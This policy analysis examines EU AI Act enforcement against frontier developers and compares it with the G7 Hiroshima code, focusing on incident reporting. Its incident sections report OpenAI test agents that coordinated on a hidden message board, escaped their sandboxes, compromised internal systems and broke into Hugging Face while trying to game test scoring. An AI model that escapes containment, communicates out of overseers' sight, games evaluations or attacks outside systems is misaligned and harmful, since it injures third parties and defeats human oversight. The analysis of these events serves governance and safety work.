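Even if the Act applies, an escape does not prove that the company broke it. The Commission would still have to show, for example, that the company's risk assessment or security was inadequate. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points to a similar issue in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether regulators should accept that argument or examine what the company did to keep control.

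Timing could also complicate any fine. The companies disclosed these incidents in July, when their duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. They might argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August.

### Does the Act cover models used only inside a company?

The AI Act does not clearly cover companies' internal use of their models, whereas California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly covers risks from such use. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Companies use such models to write software and help build later models, so the risks can begin well before release.

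The best evidence that the Act applies to systemic-risk models used only inside a company is Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not create duties on their own. Recital 97 exempts some models used only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission took the same position in its 2024 guidance. Pistillo points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

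The main argument against applying the Act to models used internally comes from the wording of Article 2. The Act covers both placing AI systems on the market and "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that a company could use this difference to argue that internal use does not bring a model under the Act.

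Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exclusion for a model that only helps to train other models, but the claim would be much weaker if the developer's lawyers and recruiters used the same model.

Whether the Act applies also depends on location. Pistillo argues that it could apply when staff in a company's EU offices use an internal system, but it isn't clear how courts will interpret "in the Union". A company that kept the model on American servers, for American staff, would have a stronger argument that the Act doesn't apply.

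Pistillo concludes that the Act can cover a model because of its internal use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research, but probably does not cover testing before any such use. This reading gives effect to both the recital and the exclusions. It would still not cover early tests, during which an agent might escape.

### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in the responsible unit in July. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit's staff, most of whom have technical backgrounds, have to read long model reports, follow up incidents and assess replies from companies that employ far more specialists.

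On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so at least some EU officials can examine leading models directly.

The AI Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In March, before the Office's powers applied, an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Scientific Panel members have since warned that many incidents may go unreported. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profits, including CeSIA, called for the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.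 That capacity seems more urgent than larger fines, because the Commission can only punish failures it knows about.

### Developers abroad and models kept out of Europe

Because most frontier developers are based outside the EU, the Commission's main leverage over them is their access to European customers. It has much less leverage over a company that earns little in Europe. Recalling an open-weight model would also do little about the copies people had already downloaded.

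Developers could also keep their best models out of Europe, but there is little evidence so far on how often the Act leads them to do so. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that a study of patents, medical device approvals and venture capital found no lasting change in access to the European market after the EU announced the Act. None of those measures tracks frontier models, however. In September, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

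Withholding a model from the EU would only partly protect Europeans. They could not misuse it, but someone elsewhere could use it to attack them, and its agents could still escape. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, and it could have done so even if no European had bought the model.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a related weakness in restricting a model after an incident, because the provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model. He suggests that regulators could instead require preventive steps, such as limiting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems. That would do more to prevent escapes than withdrawing a product from sale.

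### Pressure from the United States

The American government can restrict access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, and could use this power against the EU if it enforces its rules. European leaders want more access to such models, which gives Washington bargaining power. So far there is no clear public evidence that American pressure has stopped or delayed a particular enforcement step.

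American authorities have also started inquiries. Bot Mutiny notes that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. This makes it harder to portray the European questions as an attack on American companies. But the EU and the US remain far apart on global rules. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels had failed to win over President Trump and hoped his party's losses in the November midterm elections would make an agreement more likely.

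### Do EU rules spread through market size?

Supporters of EU regulation often argue that it spreads abroad because the European market is so large, a process known as the "Brussels effect". A company may find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, and other governments may then copy those rules. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, calls the Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI, but that alone does not show that its rules have spread.

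Frontier models are in some ways well suited to this effect. Training one is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a separate version for Europe. If it satisfies the AI Office by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or protecting the weights from theft, users everywhere benefit. Most leading American developers have signed the EU code's safety chapter, and they would probably apply much of it to models they sell worldwide.

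Other parts of the rules extend less readily beyond the EU. Companies must give their full model reports to the AI Office, but not to governments in Kenya or Japan. They can also vary their filters or release dates by country. Meta sells worldwide without having signed the code.

The EU's influence is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety frameworks with capability thresholds before the EU code appeared in July 2025, so the code partly turned existing industry practice into more detailed commitments. California's law expressly covers internal use, a central difference from the AI Act, so it is not simply a copy.

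The American order to Anthropic was the clearest case in 2026 of one government's decision affecting a frontier model worldwide. The EU might have a similar effect if it demanded a change that a company could not confine to Europe, but it had not publicly ordered one by early December. Virkkunen has said that the EU is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, which suggests that the Commission does not expect the size of the EU market to be enough.

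## How do the G7 and EU approaches differ, measure by measure?

The G7 and the EU want frontier developers to do many of the same things, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. The G7 lets the developer decide how much testing and protection is enough, while the EU expects evidence and can impose penalties.

Suppose a Canadian company is training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold, and plans to sell access to it worldwide. It has signed the EU code, but it takes part in the G7 code by sending the OECD a report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that companies have not signed the G7 code in the way they signed some national commitments.

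### During training

The company's first EU duty arises before the model is finished. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross the threshold, and then complete its safety framework within four weeks. The G7 code asks developers to manage risks during development and to keep a traceable record of datasets and decisions, but it doesn't ask them to tell any government that they are training a model. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024), a comparison of documentation rules in eight policy frameworks for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists the EU's notification duty at the research stage and no G7 requirement at that stage.

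The company also has to decide which risks would be unacceptable. The G7's clause on this looks stricter than the EU's, but the company could build almost any model and argue that the clause did not apply. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* says that organisations should not build or release systems that help terrorists, encourage crime or create "substantial risks" to people's safety or rights, and calls such systems "not acceptable". However, the G7 does not define "substantial", and it accepts that a model with offensive cyber abilities may be worth having for defence.

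The EU's safety chapter has no comparable ban, so a company may proceed with a dangerous model if it can justify its claim that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. But it must first define measurable tiers of capability. For example, one biological tier might be the ability to help a graduate student complete a step that normally needs a specialist. If the model reached that tier, the company could still rewrite its framework, but it would have to send the AI Office the new version and a log of what had changed and why.

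### Testing the model

The G7 recommends internal and independent external tests at several points, especially before release. It lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider "as appropriate", including weapons, cyberattacks, bias, threats to democracy and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Another is that models might copy themselves or train other models. This is part of what officials now call loss of control, and G7 leaders named it three years before the digital ministers used that phrase.

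The EU code names fewer risks that every company must assess than the G7 code does, but its testing rules are much more detailed. Suppose a company's model refuses to answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Under the G7 code, the company could report the refusals as a good result. Under the EU code, its testers must try to draw out the dangerous ability as skilfully as a relevant attacker would. They must also check whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and might find that a few hours of retraining removes the refusals.

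The G7 encourages external testing but doesn't define independence or specify what outsiders should be able to see, so a consultancy's two-day review of the finished product might count. Under the EU code, the company needs qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the EU text, the company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test. The company must also include any available reports from the evaluators in its own report to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality.

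### Protecting the weights and deciding on release

The G7 asks developers to keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access. Developers' programmes for detecting insider threats should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property". The standard therefore depends on each company's own practice, and is lower for a company that protects its trade secrets poorly.

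The EU code bases its security requirements on the attackers a company has to plan for, which include professional hacking teams and insiders. The listed measures include encryption with at least 256-bit security and background checks on staff who could gain access to the model weights.

The G7 expects developers to test whether a model is fit for release and to publish the results, but it does not specify which results should stop a release. Under the EU code, a company can release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must record how it reached that decision. Neither system requires an outsider to approve the release, but in the EU the AI Office can read the company's reasons and the Commission can act on them.

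### After release

The G7 asks the company to watch for misuse and weaknesses and suggests rewarding outsiders who find them. The company should also update its OECD report every year. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials may ask for more information between reports and can remove an organisation that does not reply in time.

Suppose the company gives its model a tool for running code on customers' computers three months after release. If this materially changes what the model can do, the company must reassess the risks and update its EU model report before it offers the tool. Independent evaluators must also get free access to the released model, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Serious incidents have separate deadlines.

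Under the EU code's transparency chapter, businesses that build on the model should normally receive the information they need within 14 days of asking, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the model's developer must keep its documentation for ten years.

The table assumes that the company has signed the EU code.

| Step | What the G7 invites | What the EU requires | If the developer does nothing |
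|---|---|---|---|
| Starting training | No notification | Notify the Commission within two weeks | G7: nothing. EU: the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company |
| Defining unacceptable risk | Avoid "substantial risks" | Set measurable tiers and justify them | G7: the company can report a general decision process instead. EU: the company has no agreed basis for going ahead |
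| Testing | Test at several points for seven kinds of risk | Test rigorously for four specified risks and any others identified | G7: nothing. EU: the Commission can test the model and fine the company |
| External evaluation | Include independent testing | Use qualified outsiders for each risk, with two exceptions | G7: nothing. EU: the company breaks the code unless an exception applies, and must show compliance another way |
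| Securing the weights | Limit access and watch for insiders | Withstand a defined attacker | G7: nothing. EU: the Commission can order better protection |
| Deciding on release | Reduce the risks found | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | G7: nothing. EU: the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| Documentation | Publish reports on major releases and answer the OECD's questions | Send the AI Office a full model report | G7: the OECD does not list the company. EU: the Commission can demand documents and impose a fine |
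| Monitoring | Watch for misuse and report yearly | Monitor continuously and update the model report, generally every six months | G7: the OECD can remove the company from its list. EU: the Commission can order corrections and impose a fine |

The EU entries in the last column are mostly powers, which the Commission has hardly begun to use.

### Public reports on companies, confidential reports on models

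The G7 code calls for a public report on every significant new release, including details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, but the OECD does not collect these reports. Its questionnaire is mainly about how an organisation works, so the G7's monitoring largely omits the code's most specific request about models.

A report on an organisation can still include information that a report on one model would miss. Bogen and colleagues argue that organisation-level reports connect technical documents to the decisions behind them and help readers see patterns across the industry. For instance, a customer might learn whether a company's safety team is independent of the people who sell the product.

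In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives test results, samples of the model's answers and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation), while the public gets at most a summary. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails would help attackers, and companies will probably tell a regulator more in confidence than they would publish.

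As a result, a hospital in Nairobi can read the Canadian company's G7 report, which may contain no test results, but cannot read its EU report, which contains them. The same is true of a government outside the EU that wants to know whether the company was right to release the model.

### Wide aims and a few severe risks

The G7 code covers more of what society might want from AI companies. It encourages them to work on climate change, health and education, to support digital literacy, and to fund research on protecting children. None of this is in the EU's safety chapter, which is about preventing large-scale harm.

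The G7 and EU approaches differ less in subject matter than they first appear to. EU law covers privacy, copyright and the labelling of AI-generated content outside the safety chapter. The chapter also gives companies a long list of other possible harms to consider, including discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. But only the four specified risks are compulsory for every model, and most of the demanding rules on tiers and testing matter mainly for those four.

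The EU's narrower approach is more useful for addressing frontier risk. A company can fill much of a G7 report with education projects and watermarking without clarifying whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The G7's wider list gives smaller companies and deployers something relevant to report, which helps attract participants but does little to make frontier models safer.

### Why the institutions produced different rules

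The G7 needed a text that eight participants could accept without rewriting their laws. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, the EU and Canada were working on laws that covered many industries, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for powerful models alone. So the G7 code allows jurisdictions to implement it in their own ways. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds similar caution in Southeast Asia, where the regional group ASEAN specified that its AI guidelines do not override national law.

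The EU has a legislature and a single market to regulate. If each of its 27 member states decided for itself what "appropriate" testing meant, a model could be lawful in Portugal and unlawful in Poland. The single market exists to prevent such differences, so the EU needs common rules, and it can enforce them by restricting access to that market.

The two texts are also connected. G7 leaders saw their code partly as a stopgap, asking companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the G7 code had directly inspired some sections of the Act (CSIS, *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*). The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the G7 code, so the code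 can only have influenced later additions.

The Act also requires EU codes of practice to take international approaches into account. All four of the EU's specified risks have at least a partial counterpart in the G7's 2023 list. The weapons and cyberattack risks match closely. The G7 also lists self-copying models, which are one route to the EU's loss-of-control risk, and disinformation, which overlaps with the EU's harmful manipulation risk.

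### Do voluntary codes adapt faster?

The argument for voluntary codes is that legislatures can take years to change a law, while a leading model may be out of date within months. Officials can revise a voluntary code without a vote in parliament, and companies have less reason to contest the wording.

The treatment of AI agents seems to support this. The OECD added questions about agents to its second questionnaire. By contrast, the EU had not updated its compute threshold by July 2026, although the chairs had warned that it would soon cover too many models.

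But the EU addressed agents more than ten months before the OECD launched its new questions. Its safety chapter of July 2025 treated a model's access to tools and its ability to act autonomously as possible sources of risk. The chapter also requires "state-of-the-art" testing, so companies have to adopt better methods as they appear, even if nobody amends the text. The G7 calls its code a "living document", but the OECD changed the questions about the code, not the code itself, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is still built around the same 11 actions.

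How fast a rule adapts seems to depend more on where its details are written than on whether it is binding. A questionnaire or a code of practice is easier to update than a number in a statute. Voluntary texts still have some advantage, because the OECD can rewrite a question without exposing anyone to a fine, but the absence of fines also means companies can give the question less attention.

### Do only duties bind a reluctant developer?

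The difference is clearest with Meta, which has never reported under the G7 code and refused to sign the EU code. The G7 can only invite it again, but the AI Act still applies to any general-purpose model that Meta supplies in the EU.

xAI and Mistral had not reported to the OECD by the end of November 2026 either, but both signed the EU's safety chapter. A likely reason is that they had to comply with the Act anyway, and signing made this simpler. Two companies are a small sample, and a signature is only a promise. Still, it is hard to explain the difference by saying that these companies object to all safety commitments.

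A legal duty can also make a company disclose more than it would voluntarily. OpenAI reported to the OECD voluntarily but did not state how much risk it would tolerate. The EU code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office measurable risk tiers and explain why they keep risk acceptable.

Legal duties work only if they are enforced, and the think tank interface argues that the EU code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The EU's duties may also not apply to a company that keeps its model out of the EU. Such a company might still answer a G7 questionnaire if its customers wanted it to, so a voluntary code can sometimes cover companies that a law does not.

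The EU has partly combined the two approaches. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, continental Europe was long sceptical of industry codes, which had a stronger tradition in Britain, but came to accept them when the law provided a backstop. The AI Act provides one for the EU code. The G7 code has none, though a member government could supply one by writing parts of it into national law.

### What published comparisons have found

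In September 2024, before the EU code existed, Howell and Ifayemi found few conflicts between the frameworks, mainly because most of them contained so little detail. The G7, for example, asked for "meaningful information" about models without explaining what that meant. Howell and Ifayemi warned that inconsistencies could appear as governments filled in the details, and recommended that Canada, which was about to take over the G7 presidency, develop the G7 code in step with the EU's. Canada prioritized growth and adoption instead, and the OECD's more detailed questionnaire came out ten months after the EU code.

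Habuka and Socol de la Osa were more optimistic about compatibility and found that the G7 code fits well with G7 members' rules. Frameworks with compatible aims can still require separate paperwork, however. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also wanted the G7 to add a common vocabulary, harmonised standards for each stage of an AI system's life and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress.

The most recent comparison, by Ségerie and Salter, uses the 2026 questionnaire and finds that a little under half of its questions overlap with EU rules. This is encouraging, but questions that cover the same subject as an EU rule may require less detail. A paragraph on external testing may satisfy the OECD, while the AI Office expects the test results and an explanation of who the evaluators were. The count also starts from the OECD's questions, so it does not measure how much of the EU's safety chapter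 a G7 report would cover. That share is presumably much lower.

### Could one set of documents serve both?

The Canadian company would save work by writing its EU documents first. It could take its G7 answers on thresholds, security and outside testing from them, remove sensitive details, and add material on research and social projects. It could not do the reverse, because a typical G7 report contains too little evidence for a regulator.

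Shared definitions would make this easier. The G7 code mentions "systemic risks" without defining them, while EU law defines the term and attaches duties to it. The G7 code also applies to "the most advanced AI systems" without setting a numerical threshold. Howell and Ifayemi recommend an early agreement on which models the rules cover, since matching forms help little if they apply to different models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, goes further and suggests mutual recognition. The AI Office might then accept an evaluation that a company had already completed for the Canadian government.

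Governments could also agree on definitions by choosing the weakest ones. Howell and Ifayemi warn against this lowest common denominator, which would reduce safety as well as companies' costs.

Cross-references are a more modest step, and they made the most visible progress in 2026. The OECD designed the new questionnaire to fit several risk management systems, and OECD (2026) presents this as a way to make rules work together across countries. Companies can also refer to testing tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. Ségerie and Salter's comparison shows companies where their EU evidence may be useful. None of this gives a G7 report legal standing in the EU. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that the AI Office share with the OECD and the Network what it learned from drafting the code, which could bring later versions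 closer together.

Technical standards could link the two approaches more firmly. ISO and IEC write international standards. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write European ones, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as their own. If the European Commission then accepted that standard under the AI Act, companies that followed it would be legally presumed to comply. They could cite the same standard in their G7 reports, since action 10 encourages its use. The EU's safety chapter already partly allows for this, since signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

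ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so it suits the G7's questions about policies and responsibilities. It is much less useful for an EU model report, because a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. A standard for model reports would have to specify how to test for biological or cyber capabilities and how much effort to put into eliciting them. Experts still disagree about the best methods, so such a standard would be hard to write and could soon be out of date.

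In late 2026 the EU code was still serving in place of a European standard for frontier models. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) had described it as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies developed the technical standards. Writing about the first draft in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, CSIS expected the code to have effects similar to a presumption of compliance. The G7 chair's statement of October 2026 refers to the standards bodies, but Akinai's account of it mentions no particular standard or date. The Canadian company can therefore reuse much of its evidence but must still prepare separate documents for the OECD and the AI Office.

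## Who must be told when a frontier model causes an incident?

No single body receives reports of every serious incident involving a frontier model. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The G7 asks companies how they share such information, and the OECD mostly collects what the press has reported. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed how far each arrangement would cover such an incident.

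### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities and ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

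Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were working on tasks that accidentally had no solution. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

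OpenAI gives most of the dates in its technical report:

- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security alert leads staff to agents in a cybersecurity test. They decide that they do not need to stop it.
- 5 July: staff discover that an intruder has administrator-level control of an internal software service. They take it offline, and testing resumes two days later.
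- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
- 19 July: an alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

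Hugging Face, the victim, therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, but the people who led its response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

### The EU's definition and deadlines

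Only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own requirement in SB 53.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
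- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, sets deadlines for this based on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
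| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because the authorities can still limit the damage from a failing grid or a spreading cyberattack if they hear quickly.

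The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the company's response and recommendations to the authorities. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

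### Which deadline would the Hugging Face case trigger?

The five-day deadline fits best. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, which is a cyberattack by any ordinary definition. Nobody died, and there is no sign of irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July.

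Cybersecurity breaches appear in the code's deadlines but not in the Act's definition, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail. A strict reader could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes a harm listed in the Act. In the Hugging Face incident, that would probably be serious harm to property, or a breach of data protection rules if the agents reached personal data. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

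Little official guidance exists on the definition. According to DLA Piper (2025), the EU AI Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, and industry has widely criticised them. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance, but it covers high-risk AI systems, whose providers report to national authorities under a separate duty in Article 73.

OpenAI appears to have told the Commission in time. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI gave notice within about a day of making the connection. It is less clear whether this was a formal report with everything the code requires. The AI Office later sent both companies formal questions.

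### Two other incidents at OpenAI

The definition explains OpenAI's later decisions less well. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with messages to one another. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the incident met the Act's threshold, since no published account mentions a death, a disrupted service or serious damage. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just promised to disclose more.

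A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The spokesperson added that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI thus reported an event that probably fell below the threshold but did not formally report another that officials were already discussing with the company. Neither case proves that OpenAI broke the rules. But if the definition is such a poor guide to what a company will file, the AI Office cannot safely use the number of reports to measure how many serious incidents occur.

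### What the G7 and the OECD would have collected

The G7's reporting framework covers a company's general practice, not individual events. The first questionnaire included questions on whether an organisation shares information about incidents, whether it learns from incident reports, including those of other organisations, and whether it records what it did about each report. OpenAI could have answered all of them truthfully without mentioning Hugging Face.

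The reports also come far too late to warn anyone. Companies report only once a year, and the first reports after the break-in appeared more than ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. They may still be useful to someone studying how companies handle incidents.

The OECD has two other tools that deal with individual events. One is its AI incident monitor, which gathers cases from news reports around the world. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Because the monitor relies on news reports, it could have picked up the Hugging Face case from 16 July, but not the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May. It will also tend to miss harms in countries with little press coverage of AI.

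In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 criteria that governments and others can use to describe an incident, including the type and severity of harm, who was harmed and which AI system was involved. It does not require anyone to report. If Japan and Brazil both used it, their records would describe the same kind of event in the same terms, so officials could count similar cases together.

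The EU wants its own system to align with both OECD tools, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The match will be partial at best, because the OECD's monitor includes hazards, while the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents and does not define an ordinary "incident".

### Do near misses count?

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. If a near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, they must reassess their safety framework. A serious incident report should include any pattern of near misses connected to the incident. But developers do not have to report a near miss by itself, and Hennis points out that the Act never mentions the term.

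The strongest argument for requiring companies to report cases where agents get around their restrictions is that OpenAI's agents had been doing so for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If the company had told a regulator in June, someone outside might have asked why the tests were still running. They might also not have seen why the report mattered. OpenAI's own staff had the information, and it did not reach the people who needed it.

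The main argument against broader reporting is that regulators would receive too many reports. Before the break-in, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's July tests alone involved tens of thousands of agents, and many small attempts to cheat would be of little interest to a regulator. METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Regulators could also ask to be told about only the clearest warnings, such as the first time a model reaches the internet without permission.

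The AI Office receives incident reports and can also recommend action that leads to a fine. Another option is for developers to report near misses to a body that cannot penalise them, which may make them more candid. American pilots, for example, can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar body for AI would need a way to raise the alarm about an urgent danger.

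### Do events inside a company count?

This choice could have mattered most in July. The EU code commits developers to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. It also treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, even if the damage is entirely internal.

On 5 July OpenAI found an administrator-level compromise of its own service. Staff had already linked earlier activity there to agents being tested. If the compromise was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI was aware of the agents' role, the first report would have been due by 10 July, a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

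OpenAI could reasonably argue against this reading. The agents had not yet clearly caused any of the harms the Act lists, and the research model was not for sale. A report might also have arrived without anyone realising how serious the problem was. Still, a rule that applies only once an outsider is harmed will usually give that outsider no warning. It would be better to make certain internal events reportable in their own right, especially agents escaping a sandbox or taking control of the systems meant to contain them.

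### Should reports be public?

The EU treats incident reports as confidential, as it does model reports. This encourages candour, but rival developers may not learn that their models have the same weakness.

OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face case than the EU rules required it to make public. Its technical report lists dates, missed warnings and planned changes, and is probably more useful to other developers than a confidential form filed in Brussels. But OpenAI decided what to include in the report. It also set the scope of METR's work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response.

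OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of America's air-crash investigators, including editorial independence, and suggested that the law might have to require this after severe incidents.

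Confidential and public reports can complement each other. A regulator needs a confidential warning within days, while other developers and the public can wait some weeks for a fuller report, as long as the company under investigation does not have the final say over that report.

### Who warns other countries?

In July the companies did much of the warning themselves. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) said it would notify the owners of other services where its agents had used exposed accounts. This works when a developer knows whom its model has affected and is willing to tell them.

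Under the EU code, signatories report incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities within the EU. The code's reporting commitment does not require anyone to warn countries outside the EU, such as Japan or Kenya. The AI Act allows officials to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement, but does not require it. In October, the G7's digital ministers recognised the need for a coordinated approach but did not set up a procedure.

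After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack by the US government. A direct channel would give Washington a way to explain that it was an accident and help to stop it.

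But the channel links only governments. The US government could not have used it before 20 July to explain an attack that OpenAI did not yet know its agents had carried out. The channel therefore depends on companies detecting incidents and reporting them to their own governments. It also depends on each government's willingness to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

### Developers' objections

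Developers worry that a report could expose a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. This concern justifies limiting who receives the technical details, but does little to justify delaying the first report, which can describe the harm without explaining how to repeat it. OpenAI told the software's maker about one vulnerability on 6 July, more than seven weeks before publishing its technical report.

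Liability is a harder problem, because the facts in a report could help a regulator or a victim build a case. The EU code does state that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position. The law firm compares the duty with data protection law, under which companies normally have 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach, even though they may later be fined for it. Companies can evidently work under such a rule. A vague threshold is the greater danger, because it gives a nervous legal department an excuse not to report.

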